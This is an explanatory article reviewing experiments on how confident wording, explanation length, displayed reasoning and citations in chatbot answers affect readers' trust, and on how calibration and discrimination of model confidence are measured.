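# Making the presentation of AI answers match their reliability

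## What readers go on when they judge an AI answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually generate fluent text whether or not it is true. Most readers cannot check an answer on the spot, so they judge it partly by its tone, length, exact figures, links and layout. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and machine learning measure how much these features sway readers and how well they predict accuracy. They also look for ways to train models so that an answer looks only as reliable as it is.

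Lake Baikal is about 1,640 metres deep at its deepest point. A chatbot asked for this depth might wrongly answer "around 1,400 metres, though I'm not certain", or it might say 1,417 metres and link to a hydrographic survey. Both answers are more than 200 metres too low, but a reader who knows nothing about lakes can't tell. That reader sees only a hedge and a round number in one answer, and an exact figure and a source in the other. If a person had written the answers, it would be reasonable to prefer the exact one, since people who give a depth to the metre have usually looked it up.

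With a chatbot, whether exact figures and links are a good reason to trust an answer depends on its track record, which the reader can't see in the reply. If its answers with exact figures and links are right far more often than its plain ones, the reader should prefer them and was unlucky this time. If exact figures and links are just as common in its wrong answers as in its right ones, the reader can't learn anything about the lake from the difference between the two replies.

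### The cues

A cue is a visible feature of an answer that readers use to infer whether the answer is right. The most obvious cue is how confident the wording is, whether it uses phrases such as "I am sure" or "possibly" or states the claim without a hedge. Readers also go on the answer's length and the explanation that usually fills it, specific details (exact figures, dates and proper names), and citations (named sources or links). Other cues are formatting, such as headings, bullet points, tables and bold type, and conversational style, which includes the first person, a friendly tone and the back-and-forth of a chat.

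Readers had similar habits on the web long before chatbots. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) cites a survey of 2,500 people in which Fogg sorted what they noticed about websites into 18 types of cue. They mentioned "design look" most often. With chatbots, the habit seems to grow stronger as the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people grade several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the graders relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also conflated criteria that the grading forms kept separate, such as correctness and relevance. Each round changed both the tasks and the grading form, so the study cannot isolate what caused the change in grading.

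### How informative a cue is, and how much weight it gets

The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied the standard way of analysing such judgements, the lens model. A judge wants to know something hidden and has to infer it from cues, as a nurse estimates a patient's risk from clinical information. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines the model's three correlations. Ecological validity is the correlation between a cue and the hidden quality, cue utilisation the correlation between the cue and the judgement, and achievement the correlation between the judgement and the hidden quality. The usual statistical version, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, fits two separate equations to the same cues $X_j$:

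$$Y_e=\sum_{j}\beta_{e,j}X_j+\epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i=\sum_{j}\beta_{i,j}X_j+\epsilon_i$$

Here $Y_e$ is the hidden quality, $Y_i$ is the individual's judgement of it, and the $\epsilon$ terms are what the cues leave unexplained. The weights in the left-hand equation measure how each cue relates to the actual quality, while those in the right-hand equation measure how the judge uses each cue. These weights often differ. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which human judges systematically gave cues more or less weight than their validity warranted.

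For AI answers, the hidden quality is whether the answer is correct and the judgement is the reader's estimate that it is. Most cues are either present or absent, so simple differences will do in place of correlations. Cue validity is how much more often answers with the cue are correct than answers without it. Cue use is how much the cue changes a reader's estimate that the answer is correct. Suppose a chatbot attaches links to half of its answers, and 70% of the linked answers are right against 65% of the others. The link then has a validity of 5 percentage points. If readers give linked answers an 85% chance of being right and unlinked ones 60%, their use of it is 25 points, five times what it deserves. An experiment on readers would find only the 25, and an audit of the chatbot only the 5. (Simple differences have a drawback. If linked answers also tend to be longer, some of the apparent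 effect of the link belongs to length, and separating the two takes the regression weights or an experiment that changes one cue at a time.)

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies the lens model to trust in AI systems and adds the conditions that a valid cue must be available to the user and that the user must notice it. Its example of a cue that people use without good reason is a humanlike manner, which tends to raise trust even though a developer can give it to any system, whatever the system's abilities.

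People can misuse even a good cue, such as an adviser's confidence. In the experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants discounted consistently overconfident advisers somewhat, but much less than they should have. They also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one case to the next, which were highly predictive.

### Why the cues are cheap for a model

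In human writing, these cues deserve some of the weight readers give them. According to economist Michael Spence's signalling theory, a signal is more credible the greater the burden of sending it, and *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists time, effort, emotional strain and reputation among the possible burdens. The burden has to differ between senders. Someone who knows a subject can find the right figure and a source for it in minutes, while someone who doesn't may need an afternoon, so detail and sources tend to indicate that the writer knows the subject.

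Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, describe confidence as a commitment. The more confidently people assert something, the more they stand to lose if it proves unreliable. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, observed this loss when people judged two witnesses to a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but once they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about how well a particular speaker's confidence matches the facts.

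That correction depends on people discovering the errors, which they often don't with chatbots. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to discount an always-wrong assistant only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%.

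A language model avoids nearly all of this effort. Writing "1,417" is no harder for it than writing "about 1,400", and linking to a survey that does not exist is no harder than linking to one that does. A chatbot that searches the web does extra work to find a real source, but readers may not be able to tell from the finished text whether it did. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that a signal remains partly informative if AI halves the effort for everyone, because senders still differ, but not if AI lets those who once needed more effort send it as easily as everyone else.

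A similar collapse has happened with job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal along with a price. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, it no longer predicted this. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These results concern people's ability, so applying them to the accuracy of AI answers is an analogy, but in both cases polish stops being evidence once anyone can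 produce it without effort.

A cue that takes little effort to produce can still help readers judge whether an answer is right. Language models learn from human writing, in which detail and confidence are partly associated with knowledge, and some of that association may survive in their output. But readers no longer have reason to take it for granted. Measuring how well a cue indicates accuracy in a given model requires comparing how often its answers are right with the cue and without it.

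### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence comes in degrees, so it needs finer measures than a cue that is either present or absent. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. For example, 80% of the answers held with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure calibration and discrimination for both the model and its readers.

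Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and six are correct. A reader assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, of which four are correct, and 0.6 to the other five, of which two are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the $N$ answers:

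$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the upper group the gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and in the lower group it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect. The ECE includes the size of each gap but not its direction, so too little confidence could also produce an ECE of 0.15.

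The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them (four correct answers at 0.9 against three incorrect ones at 0.6) and lower confidence in 2. The other 10 are ties. With half credit for each tie, the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so it would yield 0.5 here and zero for a reader who rated every answer alike. How ties are counted therefore matters when confidence takes only a few values.

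Other ways of rating the same ten answers show how far the two measures can come apart:

| Confidence assigned to the ten answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| The same, lowered by 0.15 throughout | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for all ten | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If a model is right 60% of the time and reports 0.6 confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help readers decide which answers to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to argue that research has paid too much attention to calibration and too little to discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding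 its least certain answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Factual and faithful calibration

The standard so far has been factual calibration, which compares the confidence a model expresses with the share of its answers that are correct. Faithful calibration compares expressed confidence with the model's intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of the model's own certainty, which researchers take from the probabilities it assigns to words or from agreement among repeated samples.

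*MetaFaith* (2025) illustrates the measure with the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two claims, one stated flatly and one with a hedge. Each claim $A_n$ gets a score from 0 to 1 for how decisive it sounds and another for the model's intrinsic confidence in it. The faithfulness of the response is one minus the average gap:

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

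Suppose the model is fully certain of the first claim and states it without hedging, so the gap is zero. If its confidence in 1961 is 0.9 and "possibly" conveys a confidence of 0.5, that gap is 0.4 and the response scores 0.8. The hedge lowers the score even though the date is right. A plain average of such scores would overrate a model that is nearly always certain and always sounds certain, so *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a version that conditions on the level of intrinsic confidence.

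An answer about Baikal can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. If the model produces 1,417 metres every time, the flat statement is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix. If the model gives 1,417 one time and 1,650 the next, the hedged reply is the faithful one. Yona and colleagues favour faithfulness as a target because a model can in principle achieve it by matching its words to its own internal state, without settling what is true. They also respond to the opposing view that models may hold a more accurate record of the truth than current methods can extract, in which case the search for better discrimination should continue. Faithfulness alone gives readers limited protection, because a hedge that faithfully reflects the model's certainty is only as informative as that certainty.

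### From reliability to trust

A reader's trust will match an answer's reliability only if the model estimates that reliability accurately, the presentation reflects the estimate, and the reader bases their trust on the presentation.

A model's estimate of its own reliability is misleading when the model is certain and wrong, and no choice of wording can supply information that the estimate lacks. The estimate tracked reliability imperfectly in every system that Yona and colleagues reviewed, and the AUC of a model's confidence on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85.

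A model can also contain information about an answer's reliability that never reaches the reader. In a multiple-choice example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model's confidence in its chosen, wrong answer is 0.46, but a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. They call this difference between the model's confidence and the reader's the calibration gap. The discrimination gap is how much worse the reader's confidence is than the model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed in their experiments when the wording matched the model's confidence, so at least part of the problem came from the wording rather than from how people read it.

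Readers can misinterpret an AI answer's stated confidence even when it matches the answer's reliability. The chatbot users interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, some as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and others as the proportion that came from the cited source.

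Average trust is a poor measure of how well readers judge AI answers. Schlicker and colleagues note that people who overestimate a system relax their oversight, while people who underestimate it may disregard correct outputs. A warning that lowered trust in every answer by the same amount would reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI answers, but it would also lead readers to reject more correct ones. It could even improve the ECE, as in the second row of the table, without helping readers tell which answers to doubt. The goal is for readers to trust correct answers more than wrong ones.

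## Measuring how confident wording and long explanations move readers

To measure how much a cue such as confident wording sways readers, researchers keep the answer the same, vary the cue and ask people how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, some readers might see the false claim that Lake Baikal is 1,417 metres deep after "I'm certain that", and others after "I'm not sure, but". Cue use is the difference between the two groups' average ratings. Because readers are assigned to versions at random, with enough readers the difference must come from the opening phrase.

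Experimenters who also want to know whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones need a set containing both, so that they can compute the AUC of the readers' ratings. But because the wording is randomly assigned, "I'm certain" appears about equally often on right and wrong answers, and its validity as a cue is close to zero. The experiment therefore can't show whether attending to such phrases would help readers with a chatbot that hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

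Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In the trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The rates move in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of phrases with similar rates is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues, whose own experiments used answers from an actual language model, point out that the trivia task did not.

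### Stated confidence and length

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or short trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o mini. Participants read the model's text and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

Of the 301 participants, 122 saw the explanations that the models produced by default. The other 179 saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had between 24 and 34. The shortest explanations had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]". No participant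 saw the same question twice, and the researchers spread the styles evenly across the questions.

The researchers also measured the models' intrinsic confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model in a second prompt whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. Readers of the default explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance.

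Stated confidence strongly affected readers' ratings with all three models. Readers rated "I am sure" answers highest, "I am somewhat sure" answers lower, and "I am not sure" answers lowest. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one, so length probably did not make them worse at this either. Both figures are below those for default explanations, perhaps because the randomly assigned confidence phrases added noise to the ratings.

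This experiment varied more than the hedge. The prompt for low confidence told the model to explain why it was not sure, so the reasons changed along with the opening phrase. Only the bare statements avoid this problem. In one explanation, GPT-3.5 began by expressing doubt about A, the correct answer to a physics question, and ended by stating that the correct answer was D.

The choice of questions also made the models look less accurate than usual. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of intrinsic confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected trivia questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. Readers who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. This affects calibration more than discrimination, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

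### Matching the wording to intrinsic confidence

If readers respond to stated confidence, a chatbot could help them by stating high confidence only when its intrinsic confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a selection rule that turns intrinsic confidence $p$ into one of the three phrases:

$$s(p)=\begin{cases}\text{"I am not sure"} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{"I am somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{"I am sure"} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

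For GPT-3.5, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. The wrong answer in the earlier example, which a reader rated at 0.95, had an intrinsic confidence of 0.46, so it would open with "I am not sure".

The researchers simulated this rule using the existing ratings from the nine styles, without showing answers to new readers. They kept only the ratings where the phrase shown matched the one the rule would have picked. Because the phrases had been assigned at random, these ratings estimate how people would respond to matched wording. They can't show how people's use of hedges would change over time if the hedges were consistently informative, since these participants saw mismatched phrases too.

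Both of the gaps between readers and models narrowed:

| Model | Intrinsic confidence (ECE, AUC) | Readers, default wording (ECE, AUC) | Readers, matched wording (ECE, AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.15, 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.23, 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14, 0.78 | 0.17, 0.59 | 0.11, 0.69 |

Matched wording closed roughly two thirds of the gap in AUC for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM2 and half for GPT-4o mini. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the readers' AUC averaged 0.65 across all the thresholds the researchers tried, still above 0.59. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and the same matching procedure gave an AUC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69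 for PaLM2.

Matched wording helped readers tell which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the model. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments answered each question themselves after seeing the model's answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

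The three models are several generations old. The results on how readers respond to hedges and length may well still hold, since they concern people. But the size of the gaps depends on how a model words its answers by default and how good its intrinsic confidence is, and both need measuring again for current models.

### Hedges when readers can look things up

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source they liked, so those who doubted an AI answer could check it. One group had no AI help. The others saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, though the researchers had taken them from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

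In two of the groups with AI help, a random half of the AI answers each person saw opened with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same, so this tests the effect of wording more cleanly than having the model write new reasons.

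| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct final answers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | | |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | | |

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than people who saw none, and gave more correct answers. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy between the two hedged groups, so these results don't show that the first person works better. Within each group, the drop in agreement from unhedged to hedged answers was larger for impersonal hedges (84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person hedges (79.5% to 73.4%,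 not significant). The clearest difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

Hedges improved accuracy even though they were placed at random, which was possible because half of the AI's answers were wrong and people could check them. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge on a wrong answer raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%.

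By these figures, uninformative hedges help readers only if the AI is wrong often enough. If the AI is right with probability $a$, a random first-person hedge changes the reader's accuracy by about $8.4(1-a)-3.0a$ percentage points, which is positive only when $a$ is below about 0.74. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on right answers and raised it by 15.2 on wrong ones, so their break-even point is about 0.57. Both break-even points are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a hedge that helps with an unreliable system can do harm with a better one. With an accurate chatbot, hedges have to fall mainly on the wrong answers to help readers.

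Seeing hedges on some answers may also make people warier of the answers without them. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The impersonal group showed no such effect (32.8%).

Microsoft now includes first-person hedges among the examples in its design guidance for AI products. In the same guidance, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises teams to test them with their actual users.

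### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots now show users some of their reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model generates before it answers, often as a summary. This gives readers the impression that the model has worked the problem out carefully, in addition to the cues of length and confident wording.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how a sentence about certainty at the end of a written rationale affects whether people accept an answer. They gave 68 people six factual questions each. Every question came with an answer and a rationale that ended with a confident sentence, a doubtful one or neither. People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% after a doubtful one. Because acceptance was already 91% with neither, a confident sentence had little room to raise it.

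Half of the rationales contained a deliberate flaw. People accepted 86% of the answers that followed flawed rationales and 94% of those that followed sound ones. Accepting an answer after a flawed rationale was not necessarily a mistake, because the answer could be correct. In Sun and colleagues' example, the flawed rationale places Miami in California but still reaches the correct answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast. The experiment therefore shows that certainty cues and visible errors affect acceptance, but it doesn't measure overreliance.

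Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include wrong answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed them eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong. Groups of 25 saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation:

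| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones, so people got better at telling the two apart. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4 points. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) among people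 who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those readers' limited knowledge of the subjects.

Arguments for and against the answer look like the most promising format, since people who saw them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. But each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so its standard error is around 5 points, and the 7-point fall in accepted wrong answers could easily be chance.

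Readers can find a trace persuasive without learning from it. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they rated the trace helpful, but only 36% when they rated it unhelpful. Yet they judged only 56% of the answers correctly when they rated the trace helpful, compared with 67% when they rated it unhelpful.

A larger experiment did not find that seeing an AI's reasoning helped people judge which of their own answers were right. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems of the kind used for law school admission, with help from an AI that got five of them right. People who saw a summary of the AI's reasoning trusted it more than people who saw only its answers (3.83 against 3.61 on a five-point scale). Both groups solved about six problems (6.1 with the summary, 6.2 without) but believed they had solved about eight. In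 both groups, people's confidence was a poor guide to which of their solutions were right, with an AUC of 0.59.

People who saw the full trace did worse, solving 5.5 problems on average. But Fernandes and colleagues used a different model for that group and hid its final answer behind a button, so this result doesn't show that full traces are harmful. The comparison between summaries and plain answers is better evidence because both groups used the same model.

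The results conflict on how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues asked people whether the AI's answer was right, while Fernandes and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own solutions. The two studies also used different exams. Longer explanations and displayed reasoning do not reliably help readers find errors, but these results don't show that they never do.

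### Having an AI answer at all

Experiments that compare one wording with another don't measure the effect of having an AI answer rather than none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured that effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

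In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers, and the rates were 44% without AI and 3% with it. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it.

One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 30 without AI and 76 with it. But in the conditions without payment for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. People with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, so the AI must have displaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of not knowing.

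Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid conditions gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those who were paid consulted it less often. In all three experiments, payment made people with AI more accurate, but they remained much less accurate than people without it. They declined to answer at most 8% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would lead people to decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no evidence that AI weakened it.

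These experiments can't show that confident wording caused the collapse, because they did not compare confident AI answers with hedged ones. People may have treated any answer as better than none. The experiments also tested an extreme case. Several newer models answered most of the same film questions correctly, and nobody knows whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. Accepting such advice would often be sensible.

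### From quizzes to ordinary use

Short quizzes on unfamiliar questions can isolate the effect of a cue well because the experimenter knows the right answers, controls what each reader sees and can compare large groups. The effect of stated confidence appeared with invented trivia answers, real exam explanations, medical advice and fact-checking, so it probably isn't limited to one kind of question.

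The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to everyday use. Experimenters choose questions that participants can't answer, because readers who know the answer have little need for cues. A programmer reading about a familiar language, or a patient reading about symptoms they have had for years, can partly judge the content itself. Participants in many of these experiments also couldn't check an answer, while an ordinary user may be able to search the web or ask someone else.

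The share of wrong answers is also artificial. An AI that is wrong half the time gives researchers enough errors to study, but it makes caution more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is usually right. The break-even calculation for random hedges shows how much this can matter. People also form expectations about a chatbot over months of use, so a single session with four hedged answers out of eight can't show whether they would learn to rely on the hedges or ignore them.

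Asking participants to rate the chance that an answer is correct may change how they read it, because they must consider whether it might be wrong. Someone looking up a film or a recipe may never do that, so quizzes could underestimate how readily people accept answers in daily life. They could also overestimate it, since participants usually lose little or nothing by being wrong. Kim and colleagues note that people may act differently when asking about their own symptoms, and that yes-or-no questions can't show how hedges affect longer tasks such as writing an article or planning a trip.

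## Measuring how citations and links move readers

A citation can increase a reader's trust just by being there, or it can let the reader check the answer. In the Lake Baikal example, a reader who sees the link to a survey but doesn't open it may trust the figure of 1,417 metres more, while one who opens it may find the true depth and reject the figure. An unopened citation can therefore make a wrong answer look as good as a right one. Opening it helps only if the source exists, covers the claim and is accurate.

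The results of three experiments published in 2025 seem to conflict on which effect is stronger. In two, citations raised people's trust even when some links were random or broken. In the third, links made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

### Trust in answers with good and bad links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations, shown as bracketed numbers. The citations were either valid or random. The researchers found the valid ones by searching Google for the text of the answer and taking the top results, so even these were not sources the model had used. The random ones came from searches for earlier participants' questions.

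In Ding and colleagues' study, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. Having any citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones. The abstract leaves out this difference and reports only that trust rose even when the citations were random.

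Both findings about random citations are less certain than they seem. The bracketed numbers looked the same in both groups until a participant moved the mouse over one and saw the web address. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, about one in ten. If random links lowered trust only where people saw the address, those answers would have to score about 2.7 points below similar answers with valid links to produce the average gap of 0.27. But they averaged 7.55, so the similar answers would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Seeing the addresses therefore can't explain the whole gap. People's trust also didn't fall on later questions after they had looked at a random link. Some of the gap is probably a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. The analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent,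 which overstates the certainty of such differences.

The evidence that random citations raise trust compared with no citations is also weak. Ding and colleagues report only one direct comparison, between answers without citations (7.73) and answers whose random citations people had looked at (7.55), and the difference was not significant. Based on their other figures, random citations overall seem to have raised trust by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

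*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. Everyone saw answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

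Adding references to an answer raised its trust score by 0.091 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and people's willingness to share it by 0.121 points. When Li and Aral reshuffled participants among the groups at random, an effect on trust this large appeared about 3% of the time, so this very small effect is probably real. By comparison, telling people that few users, rather than most, had found such information helpful lowered trust by 0.213 points.

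Answers with invalid references scored 0.021 points lower than answers with valid ones, which was not a significant difference. But the researchers changed only one link in each "invalid" answer. That link was broken for five of the seven queries in this comparison and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a list of invented references is as persuasive as a list of real ones.

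One of Google's own answers came closer to testing that. The query was about how governments fight inflation, but the answer included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References significantly raised trust in this answer, but not in six of the other eight.

Neither experiment can show whether citations lead people to accept wrong answers, because neither compared right answers with wrong ones.

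### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which reports a later experiment than the one on hedged medical answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered four correctly. The researchers had prepared its answers with ChatGPT and taken its links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

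Each participant saw one answer of every type: right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. Participants gave their own answer and rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta had justified its answer.

| What readers saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rated justification, right answers | Rated justification, wrong answers |
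|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

People who saw only an answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Adding sources reversed the pattern, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. Explanations raised agreement with both, although the 4.6-point rise for wrong answers could be chance.

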